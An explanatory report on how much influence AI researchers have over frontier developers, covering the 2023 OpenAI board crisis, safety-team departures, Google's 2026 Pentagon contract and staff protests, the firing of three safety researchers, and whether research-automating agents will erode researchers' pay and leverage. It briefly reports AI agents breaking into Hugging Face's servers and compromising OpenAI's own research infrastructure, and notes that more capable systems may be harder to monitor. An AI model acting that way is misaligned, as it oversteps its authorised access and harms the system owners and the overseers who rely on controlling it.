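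Within five days of the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm's investigation concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

The directors had the legal power to fire the chief executive but could not use it against a united staff who could work elsewhere. They had barely explained their decision, so employees had little to weigh against their loyalty and their shares. A strong public case might have kept more of the staff on the board's side.

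### Exits from OpenAI's safety teams

Employees who wanted more caution had much less success the following year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had led the safety team to which the company had promised a fifth of its computing power. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team. That August Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune that the number of people working on long-term AI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is a critic's estimate, but several of those who left had announced their departures publicly.

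OpenAI could survive these exits far more easily than it could have survived losing nearly all its staff. When safety researchers leave, the company can still release its next model and may face fewer objections to doing so.

Former employees did win one concession. In May 2024, in the week that Sutskever and Leike resigned, Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they already owned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. The critics had a much stronger position on this issue because the rule threatened every employee's pay, and few candidates would want shares that the company could take back.

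### Google's Pentagon contract

In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, tried to get Google to refuse too.

In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner estimated how many employees would have to quit to influence Google. He assumed that the company would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left. He thought ten people who were hard to replace might be enough, or perhaps just Jeff Dean, who was then Google's chief scientist and had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

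About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to act. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for binding limits on weapons and surveillance, with a seven-member review body to oversee the limits. The body could delay a contract by at most ten days. Google's leaders could overrule it but would have to disclose this to the AI staff in a yearly report. Demis Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner their assessment. Shortly before Google signed, more than 600 employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work.

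The contract Google signed in April included wording about what the military "should not" do with the models, but Turner found nothing binding in it. In 2014, DeepMind's founders had insisted on a ban on military use, and in 2018 Google had promised not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped that promise in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote.

The protests may have delayed the deal. Turner cites a New York Times report from March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. Dean and other researchers had just signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and the officials remembered that Google had given up a military contract in 2018 after employees objected.

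By 2026, giving in to its staff was riskier for Google because the government had shown what it might do to a company that refused. Researchers who objected also had fewer places to go. Nolan reports that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals, so a threat to join one of them in protest would have made little sense.

Dean probably never made the threat Turner was counting on. Turner infers this from the lack of binding terms, a reasonable inference but not proof. Google's decision therefore doesn't show whether one indispensable person could have stopped the contract. Dean left in August, but there is no public sign that the contract was the reason.

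Turner (2026) writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he resigned on 9 June and did not join another AI company. René Mayrhofer, a Google director, also resigned that month over the military contracts, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. Google kept the contract even though all three gave up good jobs for their beliefs.

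DeepMind's London staff sought a more lasting form of pressure in May, when members of the Communication Workers Union there voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, which would cover about 1,000 people. Only existing union members took part, and Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise. The members wanted Google to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Some staff were considering "research strikes", according to Middle East Eye's *Google DeepMind staff unionise over Israel and US military ties*.

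Google refused to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. In August the two sides were still arguing about which staff the union would represent. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that a public body can impose recognition if the talks fail. But imposed recognition would not get members most of what they want, because British law would then require Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays.

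### The researchers' campaign of 2026

Researchers got more from OpenAI in 2026, when their requests were easier to grant. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of sought-after researchers who publicly challenged their employers and pushed them to accept regulation. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of these researchers had criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill that would require independent audits.

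Employees claimed part of the credit for these changes. OpenAI said its policies followed from what it saw in its own technology, and sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable. Each explanation is probably partly true. The best evidence of the researchers' influence is a complaint from a source close to the Trump administration that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

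The largest joint effort was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, and argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, but Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed it, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026).

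The endorsements required little of OpenAI and Anthropic, since the statement does not commit any company to slow down. It also contains no threat to resign. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed it, perhaps a tenth of the staff, whereas 97 per cent had signed the 2023 letter.

On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and denied punishing them for speaking out. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, in July. He said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job.

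Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that they had acted within the rules as they then stood. They asked the company to give outside auditors the employee-like access it had promised, ensure that people can still monitor how its models reason, and set clear rules for working with outsiders. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The letter may not have made any difference, since OpenAI had promised such access before the firings.

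Outsiders can't tell whether the three broke the rules. Either way, colleagues who are unsure what the rules allow now have a reason to say less inside the company and to the people who check its work.

### Does the competition make AI safer?

Amodei has argued that a company can use researchers' preferences to improve its competitors. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that Anthropic's early investment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had attracted recruits. He encouraged them to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and said that other companies soon set up interpretability teams too. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

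Leike's career supports this argument, since he joined Anthropic to continue his safety work within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Anthropic's high retention rate is also consistent with it, although the rise in the company's share value could explain that rate too. But a reputation for safety puts pressure on rivals only if enough researchers are willing to change employers over it. The companies that signed Pentagon contracts evidently did not expect many researchers to leave.

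The opposing argument is that a safety-minded company brings able people into a race they might otherwise have avoided. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up those shares makes his warning more credible, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in its oversight.

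Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until early 2026, also wrote to colleagues that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", The American Bazaar reports. He did not say what the company had set aside, so his letter is weak evidence about any particular decision.

Safety research can also speed up the race directly. Leike and Amodei helped develop a way of training models on people's judgments of which answers are better. They saw it as a step towards making AI do what people want, and it later helped make ChatGPT popular.

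There is some evidence that developers now spend less time on testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to look for dangers in new models, while one GPT-4 tester had been given six months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, which may explain part of the difference. Companies hurry mainly to win customers, but competition for researchers adds to the pressure. People left DeepMind partly because Google had fallen behind, so a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose staff as well as sales.

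The competition can also weaken the organisations that check the developers. No systematic count of safety researchers' moves seems to exist, but two of the three people OpenAI fired had worked at such organisations. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and Balesni had helped to found Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people. The third, Korbak, had worked at Anthropic. The institute has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, while OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £2.3 million per employee in 2025, about 16 times as much.

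Some researchers move in the other direction. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and started the AI Futures Project, and Turner became an independent researcher. There is less evidence that safety researchers often switch to better-paid work on making models more capable. The closest example may be John Schulman, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on safety, then moved about six months later to Thinking Machines, a start-up with a much broader purpose. But he also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so he was still worried about the risks.

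### Should worried researchers work at frontier developers?

People who agree about the danger of AI disagree about whether to help build it. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Coxon saw that kind of danger as a reason to leave, while those who stay see it as a reason to work on the problem where the most powerful models are.

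In 2025, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, made a practical case for staying. He argued that even at a company that cared little about the risks, about ten concerned employees with a small share of the computing power could put in place protections that need few resources. Outsiders could invent them but could not install them. Competition strengthens this argument. If no developer will stop on its own, as Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, one researcher's refusal to work for one is unlikely to stop the race.

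Hassabis has defended his own position at Google in similar terms. He told his biographer that he had once wanted safety arrangements that did not depend on trust, but had decided to build trust and have a seat "at the table" when safety questions came up. Turner replies that the Pentagon contract tested this approach and that Hassabis's seat did not lead to any binding limits. He also argues that when people pledge not to support autonomous weapons, then stay when their company sells the military unrestricted AI, their next pledge is worth less. He would rather rely on binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws.

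One contract doesn't settle how much influence insiders have. Their successes are hard to see, since companies rarely announce a dangerous plan that an employee talked them out of. Turner knew of a senior colleague who worked hard to stop the deal, and he acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. But because successes are hard to see, people who stay can also easily overestimate their influence, especially when they are very well paid.

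The effect may depend on how hard the researcher is to replace. If a company can hire someone almost as good, an engineer who turns down a job because they are worried about safety barely slows it down, and would have had little influence by accepting. An elite researcher who joined would speed up the race more, but the company would also take their threat to quit seriously. That threat is useful only if the researcher is prepared to carry it out. Someone who leaves behind $20 million of unvested shares would normally expect a rival to make up the loss, but may have to give up the money if every rival willing to pay that much has signed the same contract.

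## Will AI that does research reduce the value of researchers?

Elite researchers are hard to replace, so they get high pay and some influence over what their employers do. AI agents now do a growing share of AI research, which could make researchers much easier to replace or make the best of them even more valuable.

### How much of the work AI does now

In October 2025 Sam Altman called it plausible that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Chen's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI met the 2026 goal by its own definition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

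This definition sets no minimum success rate and allows a lot of human help. In the six months before the announcement, researchers had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, Udinmwen (2026) reports newer figures that OpenAI published in November. Without help, agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at three-quarters of complex programming tasks for running finished models (inference).

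Even so, researchers use the agents heavily. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day is $1.75 million, more than the average OpenAI employee received in shares in 2025. Udinmwen reports that some researchers reach $23,000 a day.

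Three days of agent work are worth less than three days of another researcher's work. Cunningham and Shetty wrote in March 2026 that one agent could be as good as one person, but that adding a second agent helped less than adding a second person. On a very loose reading of the evidence, they thought agents could advance an optimisation problem by about a month of professional effort before getting stuck until someone supplied a stronger model or better software around it.

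Agents have already taken over some work that people used to do for one another. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

Outside measurements disagree about how long a task agents can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best public models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. A computer can check the answers to these tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on such tests with the companies' data on their own work. For tasks that agents complete four times out of five, an extrapolation gave 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure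 of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

Naam's comparison is harsher than necessary, because it requires 80 per cent reliability and some of what researchers ask for may be impossible for anyone. At 50 per cent, OpenAI's November result implies a task length of two or three hours, still only about a tenth of the 27 hours. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

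But an agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if somebody checks its work. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the gain. The estimate has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this conclusion on trust.

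### Two predictions

If AI could do everything a researcher does equally well, a company that wanted more research labour would run more copies of its model, up to the limit set by its chips. It would have no reason to pay someone $20 million a year for work it could get for a few thousand dollars a day in computing. The premium paid for researchers would fall, and which company led would depend more on computing power. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed expected that experiments would hold back progress even if AI multiplied a company's research labour by 900.

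The best researchers could instead become more valuable if AI runs experiments but people still choose which ones to run, because each good choice would then direct more work. For example, a technical leader might choose 10 experiments a week, three of which produce something useful, while the next-best candidate for her job would manage two. If each useful result is worth $50,000 to the company, her better choices are worth $2.6 million a year.

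Now agents let her team run 1,000 experiments a week. If she keeps the same advantage, she gets 300 useful results a week where the other candidate would get 200. The extra 100 a week are worth $260 million a year, even though she is no better at her job than before. The people who set up experiments fare worse. At two experiments a week each, the company would have needed 500 of them for this much work, but agents now do it.

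The leader's advantage shrinks once AI starts to choose experiments as well:

| Situation | Experiments a week | Useful results without the leader | Useful results with her | Her value a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People run the experiments | 10 | 2 | 3 | $2.6 million |
| Agents run them, people choose | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | $260 million |
| AI chooses almost as well as she does | 1,000 | 290 | 300 | $26 million |
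| AI chooses as well as she does | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | $0 |

The next-best candidate's judgment becomes worthless once AI picks useful experiments 20 per cent of the time, because the company can then get the same results without a person. The leading candidate stays valuable for longer. When AI has closed nine-tenths of the gap between the two candidates, she is worth ten times as much as before AI agents arrived. One more percentage point of improvement then makes her judgment worthless too. High pay for top researchers therefore doesn't mean that automation is far away.

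The $260 million figure is certainly too high. In a 40-hour week, the leader would have less than two and a half minutes for each of 1,000 experiments, so she would have to set a general direction and leave the details to agents. If that cut her edge from ten percentage points to one, she would add 10 useful results a week instead of 100. Many of the 1,000 experiments would also duplicate each other's findings.

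AI systems that do research would need chips too. A company with a fixed amount of computing can run 100 times as many experiments only by making them far smaller, and small experiments can mislead. OpenAI already seems to have more experiments than its chips can run. In August new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and within a week the computing used for one kind of training on such models fell by 59 per cent. Training for other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing.

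Faster programming does not speed up the rest of a researcher's job. Someone who spends half her time writing code can at most double her output if coding takes no time and the rest of her work takes as long as before. Thomas Kwa of METR uses this kind of reasoning to explain why a rise in Anthropic's code output need not mean an equal rise in the speed of its research. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend more of their time on whatever is hardest to automate. If that turns out to be choosing experiments, people who choose them well will be in a strong position for a while.

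### Can AI choose what to work on?

So far AI is much worse at this than at programming. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgment that no program can check, although philosophy is very different from deciding how to train a model.

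OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced for researchers by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning in August. The amount of text probably understates agents' role in planning, since a decision that redirects a month of work may take only a paragraph. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Judgment is hard to train because the usual method, reinforcement learning, needs quick and clear feedback on each attempt. Tests provide this for code, but it may take a year to find out whether a new research direction works, and even then people may disagree about whether it was the best choice.

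AI could learn some parts of research taste sooner than others. Researchers usually learn fairly soon whether a small experiment worked, and frontier developers keep records of many such experiments. A developer could train a model to predict each result from the proposal, rewarding it for correct predictions. More experiments would provide more training data, and OpenAI ran more per researcher in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. A model might therefore learn to rank next week's experiments long before it could identify an idea as important as the transformer. Many researchers' judgment would then lose its market value, although a small number would still have judgment that was very valuable.

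Opinions differ by years on when AI will automate research. Mowshowitz relays an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost all of that research is automated by the end of the year. Naam thinks such forecasts overstate both what agents can do in real work and how fast they are improving. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, which is weak evidence against the idea that human judgment is about to become one. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving even on tasks that are hard to score. It would be unwise to count on human researchers keeping their advantage, but nothing published by the end of 2026 shows that they have lost it.

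### Who is still getting hired?

Large technology companies already hire as if experienced people had become more valuable and beginners less so. At 12 of them, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, entry-level hiring was about 65 per cent lower than in 2019, according to SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026). Hiring of engineers overall was down only 11 per cent. The best-paid engineers who manage nobody now earn at least as much as directors.

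AI can explain only part of this. Hiring soared in 2022, when money was cheap, and crashed in early 2023, when AI could not yet do much of a junior engineer's job. But SignalFire thinks AI matters now, because companies have automated the debugging and routine coding that graduates used to spend their first year or so doing.

The jobs closest to frontier research have grown as a share of engineering jobs. Since late 2022, research engineers' share has risen by 28 per cent and AI and machine-learning engineers' share by 39 per cent. Frontier developers have also kept growing, and they were still bidding for famous researchers in the summer of 2026.

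Pay and hiring at these companies have not started to fall, as they should have if AI were already replacing frontier researchers on a large scale. But rising pay does not prove that agents have made the best researchers more productive, because computing budgets also grew very quickly, and in the assignment model that growth alone is enough to raise pay.

Cutting entry-level jobs could make elite researchers scarcer later, because today's leaders learned their trade in jobs where they could run experiments that failed. SignalFire warns of a shortage of leaders in five to ten years. That will not worry a company that expects to have AI that can do research by 2028, but if the AI arrives late, the company may have to compete even harder for experienced researchers.

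### How long will the pay last?

Some researchers told Axios they fear their bargaining power may not last. Researchers with this fear should want to be paid early, while employers who expect the same should want to delay payment.

Suppose a researcher joins an AI company at the end of 2026 with $40 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. By March 2028 she will own $12.5 million of them. If OpenAI has its automated researcher by then and her employer has one too, her employer could dismiss her and keep the other $27.5 million. In that case, she would have done better with $20 million that vested within a year. Shorter vesting schedules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit this reasoning, although ordinary competition for staff explains them just as well.

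Pay for a few technical leaders will probably stay very high, and may rise, as long as AI agents need direction and computing budgets keep growing. Researchers whose main strength is carrying out other people's ideas are at greater risk of losing value. Their pay could hold up for a time because the companies are rich and agents still need supervision, but the reason to pay them so much weakens each time the agents improve.

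Some of the most valuable work in the meantime may be automating research. OpenAI reportedly hired Lilian Weng to do this. The work could make thousands of researchers less valuable, including Weng, but no single researcher can protect the profession by turning down the job, because the company would hire someone else.

Researchers would lose influence along with pay. The OpenAI board gave in to its staff in 2023, when 700 of them threatened to resign, because the company could not run without them. The same threat would be much weaker against a company that could keep training models with agents and a few loyal managers.

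### What AI might not replace

A company whose AI does excellent research still has to decide how much risk to accept, which uses to refuse and when to stop a training run. AI can give advice on these decisions, but they depend on whose interests count as well as on skill. OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems. Leaving such decisions to people protects the position of whoever has the authority to make them, which may be a chief executive, a board or a government, but it does much less for a brilliant researcher without that authority.

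The need to check AI's work could make some researchers more valuable. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. A company that hands more work to agents needs people who can tell when the results are wrong or the agents are misbehaving. AI can do some of the checking, but then the company has to know whether to trust that AI. OpenAI notes that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, so the few people who can monitor them well may become scarcer.

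Courts and regulators also want a person to hold responsible. They can fine a company or question an executive under oath, but they cannot punish a model in any way that matters to it or to the public. This need for an accountable person will keep some people in their jobs, but it will not keep their pay at $20 million, because plenty of competent people would accept responsibility for less.

If AI makes researchers less valuable, a technical leader's ability to attract them will become less valuable too. The leader's ability to raise money may stay valuable for longer, since investors have to trust someone with their billions even if AI does most of the work. Discovery Loop's investors, for example, were betting mainly on its founders.
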